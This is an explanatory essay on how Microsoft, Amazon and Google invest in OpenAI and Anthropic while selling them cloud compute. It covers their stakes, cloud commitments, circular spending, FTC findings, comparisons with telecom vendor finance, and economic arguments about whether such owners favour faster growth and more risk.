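# Cloud companies as investors in AI labs: Microsoft, Amazon, Google and their interest in selling compute

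## Who owns what: the cloud companies' stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Amazon, Microsoft and Google run the three largest cloud computing businesses, and all three own shares in companies that make the most capable AI models. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, the maker of Claude. They also rent these labs the computers that run their models, so much of the money they invest returns to them as sales. Such an investor may want a lab to grow faster, and may accept more danger to the public, than one whose money is spread across the whole economy. Whether this is true depends partly on the size of the stakes and the kind of shares the companies hold.

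### What a cloud company sells

A hyperscaler is a company that runs data centres on a very large scale and rents out their computing power. Most of its customers use the machines for ordinary jobs, such as running a shop's website or storing a hospital's records. AI labs mainly rent compute, which here means processing capacity, chiefly from specialised AI chips. Nvidia designs most of these chips, but Google and Amazon also design their own, called TPUs and Trainium respectively.

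A frontier lab (one that trains models at the limit of what is currently possible) needs compute at every stage of its work. A new model starts out as a huge set of numbers chosen more or less at random. During training, tens of thousands of chips process text, images and exercises for weeks or months, adjusting those numbers a little at each step. Using the finished model also takes compute, because the chips must run a calculation over the numbers to produce each fragment of a word. An AI agent that works on a piece of software for hours uses far more compute than a short question, which needs little. The labs also run experiments, many of which never lead to a product. More compute has fairly reliably produced better models, so a lab that wants to stay in front cannot cut back on it much.

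The industry measures these needs in gigawatts of electricity. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. With its results for the first quarter of 2026, Amazon announced that OpenAI would use about two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and that Anthropic would secure up to five. Very few companies can build on that scale. Staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied partnerships between cloud companies and AI labs in a January 2025 report. One respondent told them that only a few companies could surpass the best models of the day, and that partnering with a cloud company was an important way for a lab to stay ahead.

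The labs had a reason to take the cloud companies' money, and the cloud companies had reasons to offer it beyond a good return. An employee at one cloud company wrote, in an internal document quoted by the FTC, that the company would miss out on know-how if it waited for its own models to mature, and would learn sooner through a partnership. The result was the cloud investor, a hyperscaler that holds shares in an AI lab and also sells it compute.

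### Microsoft and OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab and set up a profit-making arm under the nonprofit in 2019. That July, Microsoft invested $1 billion, and OpenAI agreed to use Microsoft's Azure as its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft invested more in 2021. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous, Microsoft promised a further sum that press reports put at $10 billion, bringing its total commitment to about $13 billion. In return, Microsoft received a right to part of the profits up to a cap, rather than ordinary shares. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

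In October 2025 OpenAI recapitalised, replacing these unusual claims with stock. Its profit-making arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. The nonprofit kept control. Microsoft received 27% on an "as-converted" basis, which treats every security that could turn into ordinary stock as if it had already done so. The markets site Parameter valued this stake at $135 billion. Microsoft had by then paid in $11.6 billion of the $13 billion, and on its earnings call the day after the recapitalisation it told investors that it had "roughly 10Xed" its money.

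Microsoft still held about 27% of OpenAI in the spring of 2026 and had paid in $11.8 billion. Its revenue from OpenAI has grown since then, reaching $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop (2026) in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*. OpenAI is not yet publicly traded but plans to list in 2027, so any valuation of Microsoft's stake still rests on private deals.

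### Google, Amazon and Anthropic

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google bought a stake for roughly $300 million around the start of 2023 and agreed that October to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon announced its first investment, of up to $4 billion, in September 2023, and in November 2024 it promised another $4 billion. FTC staff reported in January 2025 that investment across the three partnerships, including Microsoft's with OpenAI, totaled a little over $20 billion.

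Anthropic's valuation grew from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion in May 2026, and Google and Amazon both invested more as it rose. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion, paying $10 billion immediately and making the other $30 billion conditional on milestones, according to *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026). Amazon had invested about $8 billion by then. It added $10 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*.

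Anthropic then went public, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at an offer price of $83. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the public offering raised roughly $81 billion and was the largest on record. The shares closed at just over $97 on the first day and fell to $88.91 on the second. When the offering closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks managing the sale had also used their option to buy extra shares, which raised the public offering to $93.5 billion.

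Alongside the public sale, seven companies privately bought $26 billion of Anthropic stock at the same price. Google bought about $10 billion, and Microsoft also took part, but Amazon did not. Five of the seven already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google's purchase counted towards the financing it had already promised, so the amount Anthropic could still request fell from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic got the money sooner and without having to meet the conditions on that financing.

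The private buyers received non-voting Class N shares, the same class that Amazon and Google hold. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Class N share carries the same claim on the company's value as the Class A shares that the public bought, but no vote unless the law requires one. If a holder sells Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally convert to Class A. Anthropic's founders and a trust control the company.

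Published figures for Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic differ slightly. The preliminary prospectus, the document in which a company describes itself to possible buyers of its shares, gave estimates of 14.7% for Amazon and 13.7% for Google, which EconoTimes reported the day before trading began in *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final prospectus has 14.6% and 13.4%, the figures that Zinner gives and that Lichtenberg (2026) also gives in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*. The terms of the sale seem to explain the difference. The preliminary estimates assumed a public offering of 825 million shares at $74, but buyers took 980 million at $83. The additional shares slightly reduced every existing holder's percentage, and Google's $10 billion bought about 120 million shares instead of the 135 million it would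 have bought at $74. The final figures leave out the 147 million extra shares that went to the banks, which lower both stakes by roughly another 0.15 of a percentage point.

At the offer price Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion and Google's about $147 billion. Lichtenberg sets this against roughly $51 billion that the two had invested between them, which leaves a gain on paper of some $260 billion. (Anyone who divides these values by the percentages will get a company worth about $1.1 trillion, well short of the $1.5 trillion that *Fortune* reported for the listing. The larger number presumably counts options and other claims that have not yet become shares.)

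Amazon stands to gain or lose more from Anthropic than its 14.6% stake suggests, because part of its investment was in convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. Some of the notes became stock at the listing. Amazon can convert the rest only while its stake is at or below 12%, a cap it chose not to waive. If all the notes were converted, Amazon would own 23.6% of Anthropic, and the additional shares would have been worth about $128 billion at the offer price.

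Google had invested about $3 billion in Anthropic before 2026 and held around 14% of the company, under a contractual ceiling of 15%. It invested some $30 billion more during 2026 but finished the year with a slightly smaller percentage.

### Crossed holdings and rival models

Until late 2025, Microsoft backed OpenAI, while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic. Then Microsoft committed $5 billion to Anthropic, and a year later it bought more in the private sale. It cannot have bought much more than 1% of the company in that sale, because Google, the chipmaker AMD and the chip supplier Broadcom took $13.5 billion of the $26 billion, and Microsoft shared the remaining $12.5 billion with three other buyers. Even a small stake can produce a large gain when a company's value rises this fast. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* lists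 gains for Microsoft of $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic for the quarter to June 2026.

Amazon, already an investor in Anthropic, agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion payable immediately and the rest subject to conditions. The deal valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new investment, so even the full amount would have bought only about 6% of the company.

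| Investor | Lab | Sum invested | Share of the lab | Class of share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | OpenAI | $11.8 billion of $13 billion promised (March 2026) | About 27%, as-converted | Stock in the public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit controls |
| Amazon | Anthropic | About $18 billion | 14.6%; 23.6% if all notes convert | Class N (non-voting), plus convertible notes |
| Google | Anthropic | About $33 billion | 13.4% | Class N (non-voting) |
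| Microsoft | Anthropic | $5 billion committed in 2025, plus part of the private sale | Small | Class N (non-voting) for the shares from the private sale |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $15 billion at first, up to $50 billion | About 6% at most | Stock from the 2026 funding round |

*Holdings as of December 2026, or the latest earlier date for which a figure exists. The Anthropic percentages leave out the banks' extra shares.*

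A company that owns part of both labs and sells compute to both has less reason to care which one wins, but its interest in both continuing to buy is just as strong.

All three investors also build their own models. Google sells Gemini to many of the business customers that Anthropic wants for Claude, Amazon has the Nova models, and Microsoft has the MAI models. In its prospectus, Anthropic said that the three "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". It also warned, as Lichtenberg reports, that they might put their own need for compute ahead of Anthropic's. What is good for a lab is therefore not always good for its cloud investor. If Claude takes a customer from Gemini, Google loses a sale, but it earns something from the compute that Claude uses and owns 13.4% of any profit Anthropic makes.

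### Four ideas from economics

The argument about these owners relies on a few terms that are easiest to explain with a small example. An imaginary island has one ferry line, one big hotel, a fishing harbour and some shops. The ferry company owns a fifth of the hotel.

Cloud capacity and AI models are *complements*, meaning that when one sells more, so does the other, because nobody can use a model without using compute. Ferry tickets and rooms at a hotel reached by ferry are also complements. Each additional guest needs a ticket there and back, so the ferry company would be glad to see the hotel full even if the room rates left the hotel no profit.

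Suppose the hotel saves $100,000 a year by letting its waste water run into the bay, and the fishermen lose $300,000 because the catch falls. Their loss is an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who decide on the activity. It does not show up in the hotel's accounts. If a criminal used an AI model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients would likewise bear most of the cost, unless a court made the lab pay.

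*Systemic risk* is the risk of a loss that hits the whole economy or financial system, so that holding many different assets gives no protection. If the hotel pumps so much groundwater that the island's only well turns salty, the shops close and the ferry has no passengers. An investor who owned a little of every business on the island would lose on all of them at once. For AI, the term covers both the fear of a financial crash if the debt behind the data centres can't be repaid, and the fear that the technology itself will do damage that no part of the economy escapes.

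A *universal owner* is an investor, such as a large pension or index fund, that holds shares across nearly the whole economy. If the island's teachers have a pension fund that owns 5% of every business, including the fishing boats, the fund gains $5,000 a year from the hotel's dirty water and loses $15,000 through the boats. It would be better off if the hotel stopped, and its managers could conclude this without caring about the fishermen. The ferry company owns a fifth of the hotel and no fishing boats, so it gains $20,000, and more if the hotel's savings allow cheaper rooms that bring more passengers. For real funds and real harms, the gains and losses are much harder to add up.

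### How an owner's interests can pull apart

An owner can gain from a lab's profits, from selling to the lab, or from the health of the whole economy, and a decision that serves one of these interests may damage another. Suppose a lab considers delaying a new model by six months for more safety tests. An investor who owns only shares in the lab would weigh the delayed income against the chance of an accident that ruins the company. A cloud investor would do the same, but it also rents out chips, and an unreleased model needs fewer of them. A pension fund invested across the whole economy has some money in the lab and the cloud company, but far more in the businesses that an accident might hurt.

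Critics argue that income from selling compute gives the cloud companies a reason to want more growth, and to accept more risk to the public, than the labs' own profits would justify. A related argument, from the theory of universal owners, is that investors who hold the whole market would want more caution, because much of the damage would fall on their own portfolios. Defenders argue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google make the labs safer, because they have business customers who insist on reliable products and a great deal to lose from a scandal. Which view is closest to the truth depends largely on whether these owners can influence the labs at all and how much a slowdown would cost them.

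## How invested money comes back as cloud revenue

In April 2026 Amazon bought about $5 billion of preferred shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon over the next ten years. Anthropic had to describe both agreements when it went public, so they show unusually clearly how money moves from a cloud investor to a lab and back.

### The route of one dollar

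Amazon received shares in Anthropic for its $5 billion, as a pension fund could have. Unlike a pension fund, Amazon also had a second contract with Anthropic, a *cloud commitment*, in which a lab promises to buy a stated amount of cloud services from one supplier. Anthropic's commitment is also *take-or-pay*, meaning that it owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity, and generally has to pay the difference if it spends less. Anthropic can leave only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to put things right, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*.

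When Anthropic signed, the minimum of $110 billion it promised to spend went into Amazon's *backlog*, which is revenue under contract but not yet earned. Company accounts list it as "remaining performance obligations". Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, had a backlog of roughly $578 billion at the end of September 2026. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic's minimum equals about 19% of that.

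Amazon then has to supply the capacity. It builds or leases data centres, fills them with chips, connects them to the grid and hands them over in blocks. This is the expensive step, and Amazon spends much of the money before the lab pays anything. Amazon's yearly purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, mainly because of AI, according to Newsroom America's *Amazon Posts Record 13.9% Operating Margin as AWS Sales Jump 39%* (2026).

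As each block comes into service, Amazon starts to record revenue and its backlog shrinks. Anthropic may pay Amazon with the money Amazon invested in it. This is *circular spending*, in which a company spends an investor's money on the investor's own products.

A cloud company can fail to deliver capacity on time. Anthropic can cancel any part of its Microsoft contract for capacity that Microsoft has not delivered, and in late October Microsoft told investors that some of the chips it rents from other companies were arriving later than planned. A lab may also be slow to pay. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) reported that on 30 June 2026 OpenAI owed Microsoft $6.0 billion that Microsoft had already recorded as revenue.

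Money can also come back without a cash payment. Amazon had older, interest-free loans to Anthropic, with $6.2 billion outstanding when Anthropic filed for its listing. Amazon also owes Anthropic money under some of their commercial agreements. Zinner explains that when the loans fall due, Amazon can choose to deduct the repayments from what it owes Anthropic instead of collecting cash.

Finally, if new investors pay more for the lab's shares than Amazon did, Amazon raises the value of its holding in its accounts and may report a profit, though it has received no cash.

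### What FTC staff found in the contracts

In January 2024, before most of the present contracts existed, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand answers from companies without accusing them of anything. The orders covered the agreements, the reasons for making them, and practical matters such as oversight rights and decisions about new products. The companies supplied material until September 2024, and FTC staff published their findings the following January in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025).

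Staff found that the partnerships required the labs to spend "a large portion" of the cloud company's investment on that company's services. They suggested that this circular spending may help a cloud company reduce what it could lose on the lab and on the data centres it builds to serve it. They also found that the labs received computing power at a discount, so a cloud company may earn less on a sale to its partner than on the same sale to another customer.

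The study covers only three partnerships and cautions that a given term may not appear in all of them. It combines or anonymises information where necessary to protect trade secrets. It does not assess whether any company broke the law, and it leaves a full analysis of the effects on competition to others.

Andrew Ferguson, then one of the five commissioners, voted to publish the report but objected to its fifth section, where staff discussed how the partnerships might affect rival labs, the market for engineers and a lab's freedom to change suppliers. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined, he wrote that Congress and the public "deserve to understand how these partnerships work", but that a quick study of three deals could not support broad conclusions about the future. He advised readers to skip the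 fifth section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He did not dissent from the fourth section, which covers contract terms and includes circular spending, and he praised the insights that staff had drawn from company documents. Commissioners of both parties therefore supported the description of circular spending but disagreed about its consequences.

The age of the staff's evidence is a bigger problem than the dissent. The evidence from the companies ends in September 2024, when it was still reasonable to describe a lab's cloud spending obligation as a portion of the investor's money. The commitments have since become several times larger than the investments.

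### The size of the commitments

Anthropic's amended filing of 2 November 2026 gives minimum payments for all three cloud companies. Together they come to $276.2 billion.

| Supplier | Minimum Anthropic must spend | Period | Average per year | Supplier's investment in Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion | About $33 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion | About $18 billion |
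| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion | $5 billion committed in 2025, plus part of the 2026 private sale |

*Minimums, periods and yearly averages from Sean. The averages assume even spending over each contract. The investments include purchases made at the listing in November 2026.*

Amazon is due to receive about six times what it has invested, and Google nearly four times. Even if Anthropic had spent every invested dollar on its investors' clouds, most of the $276 billion would still have to come from other sources.

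The figures also change quickly. A week earlier, Anthropic's first public filing had put the Google minimum at about $114.5 billion. Microsoft's contract began in November 2025 as a $30 billion Azure commitment, announced with Microsoft's first investment, according to a table of funding rounds in *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Anthropic has also agreed to buy capacity on Google's TPU chips for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It expects to pay several suppliers, including Google, $125 billion to $150 billion for this capacity, and leaves the estimate out of its table of obligations.

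The three cloud investors will receive less than a third of the spending Anthropic has signed for. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, reached $900.9 billion in the amendment of 10 November. They include equipment leases with Broadcom and up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI, a SpaceX subsidiary. Not all of this is take-or-pay, since either side can end the SpaceXAI agreements on 90 days' notice after the first few months.

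Outsiders could learn little of this from the cloud companies' accounts. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, pointed out that the companies reported Google's and Amazon's contracts with Anthropic only as part of much larger totals. Google's parent company, Alphabet, calls its customer "a private company".

OpenAI made its largest known commitment to a cloud investor during its recapitalisation in October 2025, when it contracted to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft, more or less in return, gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, according to the terms reposted by invest24. The commitment still stood a year later, although the relationship had become less exclusive, according to 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026). At the rate OpenAI paid Microsoft in the September 2026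 quarter, it would take more than six years to spend $250 billion. The firmness of OpenAI's commitment is harder to judge than that of Anthropic's, because OpenAI has not yet gone public.

### Compute sales, revenue sharing and marketplace fees

Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in its 2026 fiscal year, which ended in June, or about 7% of its total revenue of $331 billion. In the next quarter it recorded $10 billion, up from an average of $6 billion a quarter the year before. That was more than it made from either Xbox or search and advertising, as Bishop noted.

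These sums include both sales of computing power and *revenue sharing*, in which OpenAI pays Microsoft a percentage of what OpenAI's customers spend. Under the October 2025 terms, these payments were to continue until a panel of experts confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do most human work. Microsoft doesn't publish how much comes from each source. The $10 billion is about 30% of Azure's $33.2 billion revenue for the quarter (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B*), but this percentage isn't OpenAI's share of Azure's revenue, because the $10 billion includes revenue sharing.

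Selling compute costs Microsoft much more than collecting a share of revenue, because it has to buy chips and pay for electricity. Revenue sharing is closer to a royalty, and Microsoft keeps nearly all of it.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft earn a third kind of income from Anthropic, a fee for offering Claude to their cloud customers. Many businesses would rather get Claude through the cloud company they already use, with one bill and one set of security checks, than open an account with Anthropic. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's prospectus, Anthropic makes its own contract with the customer and pays the cloud company a fee. These cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (EconoTimes,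 2026). On revenue of $16.3 billion, that is nearly $8 billion of sales on which a cloud company could take a fee.

When a bank or a software company buys Claude through a cloud marketplace, it pays with its own money and the cloud company keeps some of it, so marketplace fees are not circular. The fees do give cloud companies more reason to want people to use the models more. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon and the model runs on Amazon's chips, Amazon collects a fee on the sale and a payment for the compute, and it also owns part of any profit Anthropic has left.

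### Gains on the shares, and why they are not cash

The largest sums involved come from revaluing shares. Amazon reported a pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025 and another of $16.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon valued its whole Anthropic holding at $238.7 billion by the end of September 2026, about thirteen times the $18 billion it had invested.

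Amazon uses two methods to reach that figure for its stake in Anthropic. It held $92.5 billion of preferred shares, which it values at the last price observed in a transaction. The latest such price, from a funding round in May and June, was $58.90 per ordinary share, and Amazon valued its preferred shares slightly lower, at about $56. The other $146.2 billion consisted of convertible notes, which are loans that Amazon can exchange for stock. Amazon re-estimates their value each quarter, taking account of expected share sales such as the coming listing, and this gave about $79 a share. Anthropic valued the same notes at about $71 a share, or $15.7 billion less in total. Cape Fear Advisors explain that some gap is normal because a borrower has to consider its own creditworthiness when it values a debt. In November the public paid $83 a share, more than any of these estimates.

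The notes are a debt that Anthropic owes, so Anthropic records a loss when their value rises. These losses came to $94.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but they involved no cash payment to Amazon or anyone else.

Google's gains are harder to measure because Alphabet has reported that they came "largely from a private company" without naming it or giving a separate figure. In the accounts Cape Fear Advisors examined, Alphabet's total holdings in private companies equal about 31% of its yearly revenue, or roughly $125 billion, so its stake in Anthropic can't have been valued at more than that.

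Gains on OpenAI added $7.6 billion to Microsoft's net income in the quarter to December 2025, when the recapitalisation took place. In the next quarter, OpenAI reduced net income by $14 million, almost nothing for a company that earned $31.8 billion in those three months. Microsoft (2026) sensibly excludes the effect of its OpenAI investments from the adjusted profit it gives to shareholders, since such gains are a poor measure of how well the business is doing. Amazon's net income, for example, fell by 2.4% in the third quarter of 2026 while operating income from its cloud rose by 55%. Amazon attributed the fall mainly to the $9.5 billion gain on Anthropic a year before, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026).

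The $238.7 billion is a gain on paper. Amazon can't spend it on chips, and it would shrink if Anthropic's share price fell. Over the twelve months to September 2026, Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and paying for new buildings and equipment, was minus $42.4 billion, down from plus $14.8 billion a year earlier.

The gains are still real, because Anthropic's shares now trade on an exchange and Amazon or Google could sell some of theirs. They would have to find buyers for a very large block of stock without driving down the price, and they would owe tax on the profit. Until they sell, the gains make the companies wealthier but don't give them cash to spend.

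### What a $10 billion stake really costs

Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a lab, and the lab spends $8 billion of this on the company's cloud. The shares cost the company more than the remaining $2 billion, because it also has to pay to run the lab's work. If chips, buildings, electricity and staff for this work cost $4.8 billion, the company keeps $3.2 billion of the $8 billion, a *margin on compute* of 40%.

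The company has spent $14.8 billion ($10 billion on the shares and $4.8 billion to serve the lab) and received $8 billion, so the stake has cost it $6.8 billion net.

The general rule is short. The net cost of a stake equals the investment minus the margin on the lab's purchases:

*net cost = investment − (margin × purchases)*

| Margin on compute | Cost of serving the lab | Net cost of the stake | Fall in the shares' value before the investor loses money |
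|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $8.0 billion | $10.0 billion | None |
| 20% | $6.4 billion | $8.4 billion | 16% |
| 40% | $4.8 billion | $6.8 billion | 32% |
| 60% | $3.2 billion | $5.2 billion | 48% |

*A $10 billion investment, of which $8 billion returns as cloud purchases.*

If the margin is zero, circular spending raises the cloud company's reported revenue but brings it no other benefit. If the margin is 40%, the shares could lose almost a third of their value before the company was worse off, whereas an ordinary investor who paid the same price would lose money as soon as the shares fell. FTC staff had this protection against loss in mind. The example leaves out tax and the delay between buying chips and receiving payment. It also assumes that the company would not have made the same profit by selling the capacity to someone else.

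A 40% margin is close to the average for Amazon's cloud division, which had operating income of $17.8 billion on sales of $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 39%. That average covers everything from storing photographs to running websites. The margin on AI labs may well be lower, because they buy in enormous quantities, received discounts at least until 2024, and need expensive chips that age quickly. Microsoft does not publish its margin on OpenAI, as Prior complains, so outsiders can't check the figure for the partnership where it would be most useful.

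Microsoft had paid $11.8 billion into OpenAI by March 2026, and it recorded $34.1 billion of revenue from the company in the fifteen months to September 2026. A 35% margin on that revenue would be enough to recover the investment, without counting what Microsoft earned from OpenAI in earlier years. It may well have recovered it already, since some of the revenue is a share of OpenAI's sales and costs very little to earn. Microsoft would then hold 27% of OpenAI at no net cost and could still expect revenue from future sales.

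Once a lab's purchases exceed the original investment, the word "circular" starts to be misleading. In the example, the cloud company earns back its $10 billion investment once the lab has bought $25 billion of compute at a 40% margin. The investment can fund at most $10 billion of those purchases, so the rest must come from the lab's customers or other investors.

### Critics and the telecom comparison

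Critics say a cloud company that finances its customer is partly funding its own sales. Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures* reports that OpenAI accounts for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. The note adds that Microsoft has financed some of that revenue itself, because it also funds OpenAI, and that investors distrusted such arrangements in earlier technology booms.

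Critics usually have in mind an episode from around 2000, when Lucent and Nortel, two large makers of telecommunications equipment, lent young telephone and internet companies money to buy equipment from them, a practice called *vendor finance*. The manufacturers reported the sales, which made demand look strong, and listed the loans as assets. Many of the borrowers had built networks for more customers than they ever got. When investors stopped supplying new money, the borrowers failed, and the manufacturers lost both the loans and future orders. Winstar, an American phone company that had borrowed from Lucent, went bankrupt in April 2001.

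Like Lucent's financing, Amazon's convertible notes are loans from a supplier to its customer, and they carry no interest. A cloud company that holds shares instead of loans runs much the same risk as Lucent did, because if its customer fails, it loses the investment and the orders at the same time. It has more to gain if the customer does well, since a lender gets back only its money and some interest. It also keeps the machines, whereas Lucent had shipped its equipment to the customer.

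Defenders answer that this time people and businesses pay the labs real money for AI, and the labs use it to pay for compute. Anthropic's accounts fit this argument in 2026 but not in early 2025. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic spent about twice as much on compute and infrastructure as it received in revenue, so investors, including Amazon and Google, must have paid for a good part of it. A year later, these costs had dropped to 55% of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic received $17.0 billion from customers and spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure.

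Other costs exceeded what was left, so Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the change to extra capacity that Anthropic had bought at short notice. The loss was small next to $17 billion of sales, and Anthropic could have paid nearly all its costs that quarter without investors. Neither Anthropic in early 2025 nor Winstar could have done that.

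Some of Anthropic's revenue comes from its investors, since Google, Amazon and Microsoft buy Claude for their own use or to put into their products. PitchBook (2026), a firm that collects data on private companies, calculated that Anthropic's existing customers were spending 140% of what they had spent before. It warned that it would view the business less favorably if this figure fell below 120% with Google and Amazon excluded. So not every dollar of Anthropic's revenue is independent evidence of demand, though an investor that really uses the model at work is a customer like any other.

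The reply is weaker for OpenAI, which still spends more than it earns, so investors pay for part of its computing. But little of their money now comes from Microsoft, which paid in only about $0.2 billion more between the recapitalisation and March 2026, compared with $24.1 billion of revenue in the fiscal year. Microsoft was financing its own sales in 2023, but by 2026 OpenAI was paying it mainly with money from customers and other investors, some of which, including Amazon, also have computing power to sell to OpenAI. The money now passes through more companies, which makes it harder to trace and does not necessarily make the arrangement safer.

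Outside funding offers a second test of the investments and the valuations, which would both deserve suspicion if only suppliers were willing to finance the labs. Anthropic has also raised money from investors with nothing to sell it. ICONIQ, an investment firm, led a round of $13 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $183 billion. GIC, one of Singapore's state investment funds, and the investment firm Coatue led the next, of $30 billion at $380 billion, which included some of the money promised by Microsoft and Nvidia. The public then bought $93.5 billion of shares in the listing, nearly twice what Amazon and Google had invested between them. (The October prospectus allowed some existing shareholders to sell as well, so Anthropic may not have received all of it.) These purchases are good evidence that the cloud companies did not make up the valuations. They are rather poor evidence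 that the valuations will last, because the investors might be wrong, as the buyers of telecom shares were in 1999.

The telecom comparison applies more strongly to the bills Anthropic has yet to pay. It owes $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate, which is about $68 billion. It projects obligations of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, or roughly $106 billion a year. To pay that and keep computing costs at the third quarter's 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need to average more than $180 billion of revenue a year.

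Anthropic's sales grew by 47% in a single quarter, so this is plausible. It also had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, enough to pay such bills for nearly two years. But much of that money came from selling shares, some of them to Amazon and Google. If growth stopped, Anthropic would again be paying its cloud investors partly with investors' money, as it did in 2025. Its customers have made no commitments to match its own, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time.

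## The case that owners who sell compute want more growth and accept more risk

Suppose a lab could sell another $100 million of AI work at a cost of exactly $100 million. Its shareholders would have no reason to care whether the work went ahead. But suppose $60 million of the cost is compute, which the lab buys from a cloud investor with a 40% margin. The cloud investor would keep $24 million, so it would want the lab to take the job. If the job also carried a small chance of an accident, with expected damage to the public of $200 million, and the cloud investor bore 3% of that damage, it would expect to lose $6 million and still come out $18 million ahead.

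Critics of the cloud companies' stakes are concerned about this kind of decision. A supplier earns money on every unit of compute it sells, even when the lab's own profit has stopped rising, and other people bear most of any harm. It follows from fairly old economics that the supplier would want more growth and accept more risk, though whether a lab would act on its supplier's wishes is a separate question.

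### Why a seller wants its complements cheap

The French mathematician Augustin Cournot worked out the theory of complements in 1838, using brass, an alloy of copper and zinc. Suppose one company owns all the copper, another owns all the zinc, mining costs nothing, and customers want the metals only for brass. If the metals for a tonne of brass cost *p* together, customers buy 12 − *p* tonnes. Each company earns the most by charging 4 when the other charges 4. Brass then costs 8, customers buy 4 tonnes, and the companies earn 16 each, or 32 together. A single owner of both metals would charge 6 in total, sell 6 tonnes and earn 36. The separate companies charge too much because each ignores the sales the other loses when it raises its price.

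A company with a stake in both cloud capacity and AI models is partly in the position of a single owner of both, so it wants people to use more AI than a lab would choose to sell by itself. Economists usually consider this good, since customers get more and pay less. It is a concern only if the product harms people who neither buy nor sell it.

*Strategy Letter V* (2002), an essay on programmer Joel Spolsky's blog Joel on Software, turned the theory into advice for technology companies. Demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, as cheaper flights to Miami raise demand for hotel rooms there. The essay therefore advises companies to turn their complements into commodities, interchangeable goods that competing sellers offer for little more than they cost to make. Microsoft did this when it licensed its operating system to IBM without giving IBM exclusive rights. Other manufacturers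 could then sell nearly identical computers with the same system. Competition took away most of the manufacturers' profit, but more people bought computers, and Microsoft sold a copy of its software with each one.

For a cloud company, the AI model is the complement to make cheap. Rickard (2021), in *Commoditizing Your Complements in the Cloud Era*, applied Spolsky's essay to the cloud business and suggested that hardware now makes software a commodity, the reverse of Microsoft's early days. Spolsky had thought this "incredibly hard", because people notice small differences between programs and dislike switching, whereas a hard drive from one computer works in another.

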